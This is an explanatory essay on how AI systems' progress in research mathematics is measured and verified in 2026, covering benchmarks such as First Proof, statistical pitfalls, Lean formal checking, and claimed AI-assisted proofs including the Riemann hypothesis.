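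Another problem came from Richard Schwartz of Brown University, who had recently settled an old conjecture about how short a paper Möbius band can be for its width. He changed the setting so that quoting his theorem would not be enough. Three systems solved the problem by adapting his published proof, and one followed his paper line by line in places, down to the labels, without citing it. Schwartz expected a good graduate student who knew his paper to solve the problem fairly quickly, but thought someone who didn't might work on it for years. Solving it shows skill at adapting the literature, which is a large part of research, but does not show that the systems could have found the original idea.

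The latest round took place in October 2026. First Proof (2026) reports that ProofCouncil solved nine of ten new problems for $1,888, and that GPT-6 Astra alone solved seven for $36. Between them, the systems solved all ten. This time proofs could run to 12 pages, and referees could give negative marks to discourage wrong answers. According to *Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery* (2026), marks ran from −1 to 1, and a solution counted as correct if it scored at least 0.5. A harness called MerLean solved four problems. Anthropic's Siege solved three and declined to answer five. Humanize, which runs on an open-weight model (one that anyone can download), solved none.

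| First Proof round | Longest human proof | Who ran the systems | Grading | Best single system | Solved by at least one system |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| February 2026 | About 5 pages | Participants | Informal discussion | 6 of 10, one disputed | Up to 8 |
| June 2026 | 8 pages | Organisers | 30 referees | 6 or 7 of 10 | 7 |
| October 2026 | 12 pages | Organisers | 30 referees | 9 of 10 | 10 |

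The problems and rules changed from round to round, so the table is only a rough measure of progress. But the scores rose from June to October even though the organisers allowed longer proofs. A system that scores nine can take a precise statement from a field it was not told about in advance and, within a day, usually produce a proof that specialists accept. The proofs may still be unpleasant to read. In October the referees found the citations adequate in only four of GPT-6 Astra's ten solutions, and a third of ProofCouncil's solutions received negative average marks for exposition.

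### Problems nobody has solved

Two other Epoch AI benchmarks, FrontierMath Open Problems and FrontierMath Erdős, use unsolved problems. The second draws on the more than 1,000 problems collected by the mathematician Paul Erdős. In a fixed-budget run, a pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra solved 2 of 68 Erdős problems. Across all attempts, which cost over $220,000, it reportedly solved 5. Google DeepMind's Aletheia had earlier solved 4 open problems on its own in a study of 700, according to *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026).

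Grading is harder here because there is no answer to compare with. Specialists or a proof checker must verify each proof, and someone must check that the problem was really open. In October 2025 an OpenAI executive, Kevin Weil, claimed that GPT-5 had solved ten unsolved Erdős problems. Thomas Bloom, who maintains the online database of these problems, called this "a dramatic misrepresentation" (SiliconANGLE, 2026). GPT-5 had found solutions in existing papers that Bloom did not know about.

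When a solution survives these checks, the system has done something no mathematician had done before, which a test with known answers cannot show. Low scores are harder to interpret. Two out of 68 is far below 97.6% on Tier 4, but it is not necessarily a poor result, because the list included only problems that mathematicians had not solved. The score also does not show that the system is better than mathematicians. Some open problems have resisted the best mathematicians for decades, while others have attracted little serious effort, and a count treats them alike.

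### What distorts the scores

A system can earn a point without solving anything if it has already seen the answer, a problem researchers call contamination. FrontierMath keeps most of its problems private, but OpenAI funded the benchmark and has exclusive access to a subset. Outsiders cannot easily rule out that OpenAI trained its models on those problems, though its access does not show that it did. First Proof avoids this difficulty by using new problems each time, so it can use each problem only once. Even a new problem may closely resemble published work, as Schwartz's did. In October, three of the five systems could also search the web. This is realistic, since mathematicians search the literature too, but it makes it harder to tell how much of a success came from reasoning and how much from finding the right paper.

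All three designs favour problems that can be stated briefly. In February the organisers of First Proof kept only questions that a model could understand from one page. Abouzaid and colleagues write that most of the important parts of modern research involve working out what the question is and building frameworks in which to answer it. By June they still had no concrete proposals for testing whether AI can produce interesting conjectures or useful definitions. Short proofs may also suit AI. In *For centuries, math has been a human endeavor* (Johnson, 2026), Terence Tao, a Fields medallist who worked on one of the June harnesses, contrasts jumping with climbing and compares human experts to climbers who patiently scout out the terrain. A limit of 12 pages leaves little room to compare AI with humans on long, patient work.

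Screening can lower scores. When organisers drop problems that existing models can solve, the rest are harder for AI than a typical question from the same mathematicians. *Beyond Selected Breakthroughs* (2026) instead tests models on a random sample of mathematicians' conjectures, which represents ordinary research more fairly than either a list of celebrated successes or a set of problems chosen to defeat AI.

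Pooling the results of several AI systems makes AI look stronger than any one of them, just as a whole profession solves more problems than its best specialist. In February, pooling raised the number of problems solved from six to as many as eight. Choosing the best of several attempts by one system has the same effect. A mathematician with a new problem benefits from the extra attempts only if there is a way to recognise a correct one.

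With only ten problems, chance also has a large effect on the score. A system that solves 70% of such problems in the long run has about a 15% chance of solving nine or more out of ten. MerLean solved three fewer problems than GPT-6 Astra did alone, even though GPT-6 Astra was one of its base models, according to First Proof's *Third Batch* (2026). The harness may have made the model worse, or the difference may have been due to chance, and one run is not enough to tell which.

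The benchmarks have very few problems in each area. First Proof usually has one problem per field. Tier 4 has 43 problems, fewer than one for each of the 63 top-level classes in the Mathematics Subject Classification. *OpenProblemBench* (2026) has 46 open problems in mathematics, including 12 in combinatorics and discrete mathematics but only one in set theory and logic. To be reasonably confident that a system solves more than 90% of the problems in an area, we would want to see it solve about 29 in a row, because a system with a success rate of exactly 90% would do so less than 5% of the time. Testing 60 areas this way would require about 1,740 problems. In February the First Proof organisers estimated that a typical mathematician might create and answer only a few suitable questions a year.

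The most serious gap in these benchmarks, for judging whether AI has surpassed mathematicians, is the lack of a human score. After the June round, Nature reported that the models had fallen short of top mathematicians, and Gulf News' *AI just took the world's hardest maths test and humans won* declared a human victory. But no group of mathematicians had sat the test. The contributors had each solved their own problem, at their own pace, and the organisers accepted only problems with a human solution, which guaranteed a collective human score of ten out of ten. Nobody gave the contributors 24 hours to solve one another's problems, and probably no single mathematician could have solved seven. Tests built from open problems have the opposite bias, because they include only problems that no human has solved.

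### A test for every area

*Mathematics in the age of AI* (2026) offers a template for claims about AI's abilities, with blanks for the expense, the human supervision, the tasks, the fields, the success rate and the quality of the work. For answering research questions, a test of the claim about every area could fill them in like this:

- The areas are the top-level classes of the Mathematics Subject Classification, without the few that fall outside research mathematics, which leaves about 60.
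- Each area has 30 problems. The organisers draw them at random from questions that came up in mathematicians' work in the past year, whether or not anyone has answered them. They do not screen the questions with AI or limit the length of the proofs.
- The human side consists of five leading specialists per area, none of whom contributed a problem. They work full time for three months with the literature and ordinary software, but without AI, and each decides which problems to try.
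- The AI side is a publicly available system whose version the organisers fix in advance. It has the same three months and no mathematical help. Its computing budget for the area equals the cost of one specialist, say $50,000.
- Referees grade both sides without knowing who wrote what, using First Proof's rule for minor revisions. A wrong answer costs a point, so neither side gains by guessing.

If questions are drawn regardless of whether anyone has answered them, the human score is not fixed in advance. The AI would surpass the specialists in an area if it clearly outscored the best of the five. A small lead would not be enough. For example, the AI might solve six problems and the best specialist three. If each of those nine solutions was equally likely to come from either, because the two were equally good, the AI would still do at least this well about a quarter of the time. A score of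 ten to one would be convincing, since luck would produce it less than 1% of the time.

Testing for a lead in every area can also produce a wrong negative result. Suppose an AI system is ahead in all 60 areas but has a 5% chance of failing each area's test through bad luck. Its chance of passing all 60 tests is 0.95⁶⁰, or about 5%. If the organisers let it retake each failed test once with new problems, that chance would rise to about 86%. Weaker systems would also benefit from a second attempt, so the required lead would have to be large.

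Paying the 300 specialists $50,000 each would cost $15 million, and computing would cost another $3 million. Grading might be harder to arrange. The June round had 30 referees for 39 solutions. At that ratio, if an AI answered all 1,800 problems, grading its solutions alone would take nearly 1,400 referees. A cheaper version could test ten areas chosen at random. One clear and repeated failure would refute the claim, but ten successes would not establish it, because a system that was behind in six of the 60 areas would have about a one-in-three chance of being tested in none of those six.

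## When an AI result counts as a solved problem

First Proof's referees had a rule for deciding whether an answer passed. Mathematicians have no such rule for famous conjectures. A newspaper may call a conjecture solved on the day a company announces a proof, while a prize committee may wait for years. Five stages are worth telling apart:

- Claimed: someone has announced the result.
- Formally checked: Lean or a similar program has accepted a proof of some theorem in its own language.
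- Statement match confirmed: people who know both Lean and the subject have read that theorem and agree that it expresses the original problem.
- Accepted by specialists: mathematicians in the area treat the result as true and are willing to build on it.
- Understood: those mathematicians can explain why the result is true and use its ideas elsewhere.

Results need not pass through these stages in order. Specialists accepted the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in the 1990s, long before any computer had checked it. They accepted it even though probably "no human, alive or dead, knows all the details", as the number theorist Kevin Buzzard put it in Vice's *Number Theorist Fears All Published Math Is Wrong*. Buzzard planned to spend five years formalising a proof in Lean. Superinteressante's *Um brasileiro nos bastidores de uma revolução na matemática* reports that he laughed in April 2026 when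 someone asked whether AI would help, and that a few months later AI did the job in 11 days.

Acceptance of a proof can also stall without a formal check. In 1998, Thomas Hales and Samuel Ferguson announced a proof of the Kepler conjecture, the claim that no way of stacking equal spheres is denser than a greengrocer's pile of oranges. Xataka's *Si la pregunta es cómo podemos saber que una solución matemática* recounts that twelve referees spent four years on the proof and said they were 99% certain it was correct. Hales then started a project to have a computer check the whole proof, and finished it in 2014.

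### How a checked proof can miss the problem

On his blog Xena, Buzzard gives an example of a formal statement that doesn't express the intended problem. The statement, which resembles Fermat's Last Theorem, is that aⁿ + bⁿ ≠ cⁿ for all natural numbers a, b, c and n with n at least 3. But in Lean, 0 is a natural number, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so the statement is false. Lean still accepts it as a meaningful statement, though it would reject any proof of it.

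This mistake is harmless because nobody can prove the false statement. A mistake that makes a theorem too easy is worse. Suppose someone excluded zero but also required a and b to be equal. The equation would become 2aⁿ = cⁿ, which has no solutions because the nth root of 2 is not a fraction. Lean would accept a short proof of this statement, but that proof would not help prove Fermat's Last Theorem.

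Milder mismatches are common. When OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers in October 2026, 290 of the theorems came with Lean code. Xena reports that in about 38 of these cases, or 13%, the code does not state the paper's main theorem. One of the papers claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, a question in commutative algebra that had been open since 1960, but its Lean code proves only a corollary from later in the paper. OpenAI never claimed otherwise, but a reader who sees a paper with a Lean file could easily assume that the file certifies the paper. A sign error has led the company to withdraw three papers, none of which had Lean code.

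For some problems, even reading the formal statement takes a lot of work. Mathlib does not yet contain the definitions needed for the Hodge conjecture, a central problem in algebraic geometry, and one attempt to state it in Lean takes over 10,000 lines. The company Axiom announced a formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups, which lists the basic building blocks of all finite symmetry. Its statement relies on about 5,600 lines of definitions, and Buzzard wrote in November that he had not met anyone who claimed to have checked them all carefully. He thought the best evidence that the statement was correct was that Axiom's system had proved it. This is reasonable evidence because a careless mistake often makes a theorem false, but it cannot rule out a mistake that makes the theorem easier to prove.

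### Where the main results of 2026 stand

| Date in 2026 | Result | Area | System or people | Stage on 4 December |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 May | Erdős's unit distance conjecture | Combinatorics | An OpenAI language model | Announced, and widely described as resolved |
| July | Counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture in dimension three and above | Algebraic geometry | Claude Fable | Claimed, with a direct calculation in place of a formal proof |
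| September | Breakdown of the Navier–Stokes equations with an outside force | Partial differential equations | OpenAI's agents | Formally checked, match with the original problem disputed |
| September | Breakdown of related fluid equations with an outside force | Partial differential equations | Alpöge and Buckmaster | Three results formally checked, by their own account |
| 20 November | Stronger Navier–Stokes result | Partial differential equations | Alpöge and Buckmaster | Claimed |
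| 20 November | Riemann hypothesis | Number theory | Alpöge with Claude | Statement match confirmed, correctness widely accepted, not yet understood |
| 20 November | Generalised Riemann hypothesis for Dirichlet L-functions | Number theory | Alpöge with Claude | Formally checked, outside the joint certification |
| 24 November | Matrix multiplication exponent of exactly 9/4 | Computational complexity | OpenAI | Claimed |
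| 24 November | Polynomial Hirsch conjecture | Combinatorics | OpenAI | Claimed |
| By 4 December | VP differs from VNP | Computational complexity | Anthropic | Claimed |

The unit distance conjecture is about how many pairs of points in a plane can be exactly 1 apart. Four points at the corners of a square with sides of length 1 have four such pairs, while four points that form two equilateral triangles with sides of length 1 and a shared side have five. Erdős conjectured that for n points, the largest possible number of such pairs grows only barely faster than n. According to the newsletter Understanding AI, the result OpenAI announced was the first time a large language model had resolved a somewhat famous problem.

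#### The Jacobian conjecture

A counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture is unusually easy to check. The conjecture is about maps given by polynomials, such as the one that sends (x, y) to (x + y², y). Subtracting the square of the second coordinate from the first undoes this map. To see whether a map can be undone near each point, mathematicians compute its Jacobian determinant, which plays the role of the derivative. Here the determinant is 1 everywhere. The conjecture is that whenever the determinant is a nonzero constant, another polynomial map undoes the whole map.

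In three dimensions, a counterexample consists of three polynomials in x, y and z. Anyone with a computer algebra program can expand the determinant and confirm that it is a non-zero constant. They can then check that the map sends two different points to the same place, which proves that the map has no inverse. Both calculations are routine, so a mistake in a counterexample announced in July would have been found quickly. Adding a fourth coordinate that the map leaves unchanged gives a counterexample in four dimensions, and the same method works in every higher dimension. The conjecture could still be true in two dimensions.

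#### The Navier–Stokes equations

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids such as water move. One of the seven Millennium Prize Problems asks whether a three-dimensional flow that starts out smooth must stay smooth or can break down in finite time, for example by reaching infinite speed. The Clay Mathematics Institute offers $1 million for each problem.

In September, Levent Alpöge, a number theorist who works at Anthropic, and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University posted papers on fluid equations that break down when a smooth outside force acts on the fluid. On the same day, OpenAI announced that its agents had resolved a forced version of Navier–Stokes. Computational Complexity (2026), a long-running blog on theoretical computer science, notes that OpenAI had fully formalised its results. Buckmaster said he and Alpöge had Lean proofs of the three results they published. They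 held back a fourth, about a version of Navier–Stokes with weaker friction, because Lean had not finished checking it.

Much of the dispute that followed was about conduct. Buckmaster alleged that Sébastien Bubeck, a researcher at OpenAI, had pressed him to drop Alpöge as a co-author because Alpöge worked at Anthropic. Bubeck called the allegations "false and inflammatory", according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic mathematician claims he and Claude proved Riemann Hypothesis*. The allegations have no bearing on whether the theorems are true. Leonardo de Moura, the creator of Lean, told Superinteressante that members of the community had run OpenAI's proof, which is hundreds of thousands of lines long, through checkers they had built themselves, and that it passed.

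Whether the theorem answers the Millennium problem is a harder question. The official description, which Charles Fefferman wrote for the Clay Institute, asks for a proof of any one of four statements. In two of them, flows stay smooth and there is no outside force. In the other two, a flow can break down, and a smooth outside force is allowed. A proof of forced breakdown can therefore satisfy the wording of the problem without showing whether a fluid can break down with no outside force. News outlets disagree about whether the problem has been solved, so a tally of famous problems solved by AI will differ by one depending on the source. Understanding AI writes that OpenAI solved the Millennium problem in September, while in November Hindustan Times still counted only the Poincaré conjecture as solved.

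On 20 November, Alpöge and Buckmaster announced a Navier–Stokes result stronger than OpenAI's. It received little attention because Alpöge announced his proof of the Riemann hypothesis on the same day.

#### Claims from the last two weeks

By 4 December, specialists had had ten days to examine OpenAI's papers of 24 November, which is very little time for work on problems this hard.

One of them concerns multiplying matrices, which are square tables of numbers. The method taught at university takes about n³ steps for two tables with n rows and n columns. In 1969 Volker Strassen found a method that takes about n^2.81 steps, and before this year researchers had lowered the exponent to about 2.37. For n = 1,000, an exponent of 3 means a billion steps, while 9/4 would mean about 5.6 million, ignoring constant factors that can be enormous in practice. Taken literally, "exactly 9/4" combines the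 claim that methods exist with exponents as close to 9/4 as one likes and the claim that no method can do better. People can check the first claim by studying the methods. The second is much harder to check because it covers every possible method, and it would also be the bigger surprise because many researchers had expected the exponent to be 2.

The polynomial Hirsch conjecture concerns shapes with flat faces in any number of dimensions. On a cube, which has six faces, you can get from any corner to any other by following at most three edges. In 1957 Warren Hirsch proposed that the number of steps never exceeds the number of faces minus the dimension, which is 6 − 3 = 3 for the cube. Francisco Santos disproved this in 2010. The polynomial version is the weaker claim that the number of steps stays below some fixed power of the number of faces. It matters for the simplex method, a standard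 way of solving planning problems, because the method moves from corner to corner of such a shape.

Anthropic's claim that VP differs from VNP concerns an algebraic analogue of the P versus NP problem. The determinant of a table with entries a, b in the first row and c, d in the second is ad − bc. The permanent is the same expression without the minus sign, ad + bc. For a table with 20 rows and 20 columns, each is a sum of about 2.4 × 10¹⁸ products. A shortcut computes the determinant in about 20³, or 8,000, steps, but the best known general methods for the permanent take roughly 20 × 2²⁰, or 21 million, and the gap widens rapidly as the table grows. Proving that VP differs from VNP means proving that no sequence of additions and multiplications computes the permanent in a number of steps that grows only like a fixed power of the number of rows.

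A claim of this type has no short test like the one for the Jacobian counterexample. Either specialists have to follow the whole argument, or Lean has to check the proof and people have to check that the statement in Lean matches the claim. Until then, these three results should not count as solved problems.

### The Riemann hypothesis

The Riemann zeta function is the sum 1 + 1/2ˢ + 1/3ˢ + 1/4ˢ + ... for numbers s where this sum approaches a finite value, and mathematicians extend it to every complex number except 1. A complex number has the form a + bi, where i is the square root of −1 and a is called the real part. The zeta function equals zero at every negative even number, and these zeros are called trivial. In 1859 Bernhard Riemann proposed that all the other zeros have real part 1/2.

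The zeros matter because they control how evenly the primes are spread. One way to count primes up to X is to add log p, the natural logarithm of p, for every power of a prime p that is at most X. For X = 10, the numbers 2, 4 and 8 contribute log 2 each, 3 and 9 contribute log 3 each, and 5 and 7 contribute log 5 and log 7. The total is log 2,520, or about 7.8. As X grows, the total stays close to X, and the Riemann hypothesis is equivalent to saying that the difference between them grows hardly faster than √X, which is a thousand when X is a million.

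In August 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude had failed to resolve the hypothesis when asked to, but had produced a smaller result about the zeta function in the attempt. Alpöge was one of the two mathematicians at the company who examined that result. On 20 November, he posted a four-page note on his website announcing that he and Claude had found a proof of the hypothesis.

#### The idea from Stepanov

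Alpöge started from an argument that Sergei Stepanov published in 1969 for a version of the hypothesis in which something simpler replaces the whole numbers. This version concerns how many solutions an equation has in a finite number system. For example, trying all seven values of x shows that y² = x³ + 1 has 11 solutions in arithmetic with remainders after division by 7. Under the analogue of the Riemann hypothesis, the count differs from 7 by at most 2√7, or about 5.3, so it must lie between 2 and 12.

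Stepanov's method for bounding such a count uses the fact that a polynomial of degree d has at most d zeros, even when each zero is counted as many times as it repeats. For example, (x − 1)²(x − 2)² has degree 4 but only two different zeros, each repeated twice. If we can construct a polynomial of degree 1,000 that has a zero repeated ten times at every solution of our equation, then the equation has at most 100 solutions. The more often the zeros repeat for a given degree, the better the bound, and for a number system with q elements Stepanov's method makes them repeat about √q times.

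One can show that a zero repeats by checking that the derivative is also zero there. For example, (x − 3)² and its derivative, 2(x − 3), are both zero at x = 3. But nobody knows how to differentiate a whole number, so Stepanov's proof did not carry over to the original hypothesis.

Alpöge replaces the repeated zeros with a chain of theta lifts, one for each repetition. A theta lift turns one highly symmetric function, called an automorphic form, into another with a different kind of symmetry. According to the note, as reproduced on the blog thezvi, Claude suggested how long the chain should be. For the sum over primes up to X, the length is √X, so a sum up to a million needs about a thousand lifts. This matches the √q repetitions in Stepanov's method.

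Alpöge says he brought the argument to the right setting, after which Claude "far outpaced" him. He warns that he is not an expert in the parts Claude worked out, and that his account of them, taken from a machine-written summary, might make no sense. The outline above is his best description of the idea, and other mathematicians may well describe it differently after studying the proof. The work took about six weeks, from 6 October to 16 November.

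#### What Lean checked

Instead of publishing a paper in English, Alpöge released about 17 million lines of Lean in 175,187 files. That is probably more than all the Lean code people have ever written, according to Understanding AI. The length that many news reports gave for a written version, more than 250,000 pages, is a poor measure of the proof. It came from a footnote in which Alpöge described amusing himself with a machine-written draft. The draft spelled out obvious facts, and its first theorem began by noting that a real number other than 1/2 is either larger or smaller than 1/2.

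Eight days earlier, Buzzard had published four questions to ask about any proof "checked in Lean", and the Lean and Mathlib communities now answered them for Alpöge's library. The first question is whether the statement is right. Alpöge had proved the version of the Riemann hypothesis already in Mathlib. In this version, if the zeta function is zero at s, and s is neither 1 nor a negative even integer, then the real part of s is 1/2. Loeffler and Stoll had published their account of this statement in July 2025, so nobody could have written it to suit this proof.

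The second question is whether the code compiles, meaning that Lean can process all of it without errors. This can be difficult with a library this large. When Buzzard tried to compile Anthropic's 13 million lines on Fermat's Last Theorem, his computer ran out of memory, and the company had to lend him a machine with 96 processor cores. Dozens of people compiled Alpöge's library, and all obtained the same exported proof.

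The communities ran Comparator and a second, independent comparison tool to answer the third question, whether the code proves that statement and no other. They ran the exported proof through several checkers written by different authors to answer the fourth, whether the proof might exploit a flaw in Lean.

Andrew Sutherland of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) records in his public log, *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), that the main theorems depend only on Lean's three standard axioms. He also confirmed that the proof used an identical copy of the official Mathlib, which rules out a quiet change to the definition of the zeta function. An independent kernel written in Rust accepted the whole proof in 28 minutes. Another checker ran out of steps on five of the 175,187 files and accepted them after Sutherland raised the limit. The results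 came from the checkers themselves, although Sutherland ran them with Claude Code, an Anthropic product, which might look like a conflict of interest. Michael Rubinstein of the University of Waterloo repeated the checks and found no errors, according to Techno-Science's *An AI solves the Riemann hypothesis*.

A few of Sutherland's runs took longer, and *Гипотеза Римана* (2026) reports that his run of Lean's standard kernel on the complete export had still not finished on 22 November. Even so, little doubt remains, because the same kernel had already accepted every file separately, and the communities listed it among the checkers that had accepted the export.

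On 21 November, the Lean and Mathlib communities certified that both the statement and the proof were correct. The Lean FRO and the Mathlib Initiative endorsed their announcement. According to Xataka, Sutherland told Scientific American that the chance of anything being wrong was approximately zero.

#### What the certificate covers

The communities certified the classical Riemann hypothesis, which concerns the zeta function. Alpöge also announced a proof of the generalised Riemann hypothesis, a name people use for claims of very different breadth.

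His library covers Dirichlet L-functions, the simplest of which is the zeta function. Another is 1 − 1/3ˢ + 1/5ˢ − 1/7ˢ + ⋯, which describes how the odd primes divide between those that leave remainder 1 after division by 4, such as 5 and 13, and those that leave remainder 3, such as 7 and 11. Sutherland checked five theorems, including the one for all Dirichlet L-functions, and all five passed. A comparison tool also confirmed that they match the five statements in a separate file that builds only on Mathlib.

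The generalised hypothesis for Dirichlet L-functions has a formal proof that independent checkers accept. It lacks a public certificate like the one for the classical hypothesis, in which the communities vouch for both the wording of the statement and the proof. Mathlib already defines these functions, so reading the statement should take much less work than reading the 5,600 lines behind the classification of finite simple groups.

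The proof does not cover all the other L-functions that mathematicians study, as unwire.hk's *黎曼猜想證明獲 Lean 社群正式認證 Claude 協助破解 167 年數學難題* (2026) points out. Alpöge wrote only that he expects the method to work, with more time, for what he calls the extended Riemann hypothesis.

#### Masullo's draft

Hours after Alpöge's announcement, Ravi Vakil, a Stanford mathematician and president of the American Mathematical Society, announced that Alessandro Maria Masullo had also written a proof. Masullo worked without AI and had shared his draft, which is over 900 pages long, with other mathematicians months earlier. He was still writing it when Alpöge's note appeared, and according to thezvi, he says it is far from ready and still has problems.

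The draft is at the first of the five stages, where most claimed proofs of the Riemann hypothesis have ended. In *Initial Thoughts on RH*, the mathematics blogger Persiflage (2026) doubts that it will succeed, partly because of second-hand reports of earlier claims by Masullo. Persiflage tells readers to be very skeptical of those reports. Several people sent Persiflage AI-generated analyses reporting serious errors in the draft, but Persiflage gives these little weight because ChatGPT often describes easily fixed errors as serious.

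Masullo deserves the same patience as anyone else with a long proof. Referees needed four years to review the proof of the Kepler conjecture, and nobody has had a month with a finished version of his manuscript. If the argument works, or if others can build a proof from its ideas, he would have solved the most famous problem in mathematics without AI at about the same time as Alpöge and Claude. That would be strong evidence that the best human specialists were still competitive in number theory in 2026. A readable 900-page proof might also be more useful to mathematicians than 17 million lines of code.

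### Correct but not yet understood

Lean's kernel checks only whether each step is valid, so a person could follow every step of an accepted proof and still not know why the theorem is true. At ten seconds a line, reading 17 million lines would take about 47,000 hours, or more than 20 years of full-time work.

Understanding would mean having something much shorter, such as an outline of the argument that shows specialists which ideas are essential, where each is needed and what else they might prove. Hector Pasten of the Pontifical Catholic University of Chile said that a correct proof that people understood would complete a partial dictionary between branches of mathematics, "something like a Rosetta Stone", according to IBTimes Australia's *Anthropic Mathematician Claims Claude Helped Prove Riemann Hypothesis*. Lean has checked that the proof is correct, but the dictionary does not exist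 yet. Rubinstein has circulated a draft that explains the methods, and Alpöge expects others to find much shorter arguments soon.

Mathematicians disagree about whether he should have waited. Brian Conrad of Stanford, who supervised Masullo's doctorate, told the New York Times that it was "frankly completely outrageous" to release a proof that Alpöge did not fully understand. Persiflage replied that this view comes from a time when a proof could only exist if its author understood it, and compared Alpöge to someone who took a book containing a proof off the shelf, so that everyone can now try to read it. The blogger later agreed with a critic that the comparison makes Alpöge sound too passive, and admitted to not knowing how to judge his achievement. Another commenter said that mathematicians accepted the classification of finite simple groups even though, in the commenter's view, nobody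 understands the whole proof.

Conrad's objection is stronger as a point about how mathematicians should behave than as a reason to doubt the theorem. Withholding the proof would have left everyone else with less to study. A measure of what AI can do should use 21 November, the date by which independent people had confirmed both the proof and its statement. But if mathematicians do most of the explaining over the next year, they will have done a part of the research that the system did not do.

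### The Clay rules and mid-2028

On 22 November, a day after the certification, the Clay Mathematics Institute's website still described the Riemann hypothesis as unsolved, according to unwire.hk. The institute has not rejected the proof. Under its rules, before it will consider awarding the prize, the solution must appear in a qualifying publication, at least two years must then pass, and the mathematical community must generally accept the result.

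These rules make a prize impossible before Litt's deadline. The institute could consider a solution by 17 July 2028 only if it had been published by 17 July 2026, two months before OpenAI's Navier–Stokes announcement and four months before Alpöge's note. Even a prize by the end of 2028 would require publication by 31 December 2026, 27 days after 4 December, and Alpöge has not yet written a paper. If one appears in the summer of 2027, the institute could not consider it until the summer of 2029.

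The condition of general acceptance could add further delay. Grigori Perelman posted his proof of the Poincaré conjecture in 2002 and 2003, and the Clay institute awarded him the prize in 2010, after other mathematicians had spent years working through the details, with a readable argument to start from. Some mathematicians may regard Lean's check of Alpöge's proof as enough, while others may want to wait until specialists can explain the argument without the computer. The rules do not define acceptance in terms of formal proof, so the institute will have to decide how much weight to give the Lean check.

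Forecasters therefore need to word their questions carefully. A question about whether Clay will have recognised an AI-assisted solution by July 2028 is certain to resolve no, even though Lean's users had confirmed one twenty months earlier. The institute's list of unsolved problems shows which prizes it has not yet awarded, and for the next two years it will be a poor guide to what AI can prove. Litt's criteria do not mention Clay, so he can count the Riemann hypothesis in 2028 even if Clay still lists it as unsolved.

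## Where AI has succeeded, area by area

The best-known AI results of 2026 come from a few areas, mainly number theory, combinatorics, algebraic geometry, fluid equations and computational complexity. Litt's question also covers topology, logic, category theory and dozens of other areas. Many people expect AI to do well in combinatorics and worse elsewhere, and until this autumn most of the evidence supported this view. In October, OpenAI published hundreds of results from across mathematics, which allow a rough test of it.

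### How combinatorics got its reputation

Early systems did best on problems whose solutions a computer can score, which are common in combinatorics. AlphaEvolve works only on problems of this kind. In November 2025, Terence Tao and three colleagues tried it on 67 of them from analysis, combinatorics, geometry and number theory. It improved on the best known result in 23, matched it in 36 and fell short in the other eight.

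A more recent example is Hadamard matrices, which are square tables of +1s and −1s in which any two rows agree in exactly half of their places. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* recounts that in August 2026, Alpöge and two colleagues, with help from Claude, announced one for each of the twelve sizes below 2,000 where nobody had found any. The smallest of these has 668 rows, and a computer can check it by comparing all 222,778 pairs of rows.

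Paul Erdős's problems also shaped the area's reputation. Many take only a line or two to state, so they are easy to give to a model, and Quanta Magazine describes them as a proving ground for the big technology companies. But Erdős's interests centred on combinatorics and number theory, so successes with his problems are little evidence of how well AI can do in topology.

Some of those successes were also smaller than they sounded. In January 2026, GPT-5.2 Pro produced proofs of several Erdős problems, and Aristotle, a system from the company Harmonic, formalised them in Lean. Problem 397 had already appeared in China's selection test for the 2012 olympiad team. Problem 728 was open but minor, and known methods were enough to solve it.

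Google DeepMind's study of 700 Erdős problems counted 13 successes of some kind. *From Solvers to Research* (2026) warns against reading 13 out of 700 as a success rate, because the 13 include answers found in old papers, and nobody had confirmed separately that all 700 problems were open. A public wiki that tracked AI's work on Erdős's problems has no data after 30 June 2026, so it is of little use for judging the strongest current models.

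Jin, Ke and Sui (2026) give a broader count in *The Gold Rush in AI4Math*. They used a language model to search all 32,944 mathematics papers posted on the arXiv between 1 March and 20 August 2026 for passages in which authors disclosed how they had used AI. In 1,712 papers, the authors reported a substantive mathematical use, such as constructing a proof, rather than just polishing the English. Combinatorics had 397 of these papers, number theory 135, and symplectic geometry only four.

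Combinatorics leads partly because it is a large area, but size doesn't explain the whole lead. It accounts for 12% of papers whose main category is mathematical and 27% of those with substantive AI use, so authors in combinatorics report such use at more than twice the average rate. Metric geometry has a slightly higher rate, but only 40 papers.

Jin and colleagues measured the AI use that mathematicians disclose, which depends on mathematicians' habits as well as on what the systems can do. Their data also end two weeks before OpenAI began rolling out GPT-6 Astra.

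### What OpenAI released in October

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts written by a model it had not released. OpenAI had given the model about 4,000 problems, and grouped the manuscripts into 372 result families. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* explains that a family can contain a main result along with companion arguments, consequences and alternative proofs.

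*On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that OpenAI claims full solutions for 63% of the 372 problems (about 234) and special cases for another 27% (about 100). The other 38 or so fall into neither group. A special case can be a major result, but it may leave the hardest part of a famous problem open. For example, the release includes a claimed proof of the Hodge conjecture for CM abelian varieties, a class of shapes with unusually many symmetries, but the general conjecture remains open.

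The share of results with a Lean proof is unclear because the usual figure of 42% could refer to either of two totals. OpenAI reported that it had formalised 300 top-line results out of 719 manuscripts, or 42%, according to Signal Desk's *‘Pure insanity’* (2026). Leech and colleagues apply the same percentage to the 372 problems, which would make about 156. Either way, much of the release had no formal proof.

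By 10 October, OpenAI had withdrawn three manuscripts and repaired fourteen others. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research*, by the Stanford mathematician Shurui Liu, reports that OSVerify, a tool he helped develop, found mistakes in each of 11 OpenAI manuscripts. One of the tool's agents proposes possible errors, and another tests whether they are real. Authors can often repair a mistake without changing the theorem, so these findings do not mean that all 11 results are false.

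### Testing the belief about combinatorics

The nearest thing to a map of the release by area comes from Xie (2026), in *What the Machine Invented*. Xie used AI to read 38 of the 372 families, chosen because their problems were prominent, and sorted them under subject headings. Adding up the entries and merging similar headings gives this count:

- 12 in algebra, operator algebras, topology and symplectic geometry
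- 9 in number theory and arithmetic geometry
- 9 in combinatorics, discrete geometry and complexity
- 8 in analysis, geometry, dynamics and mathematical physics

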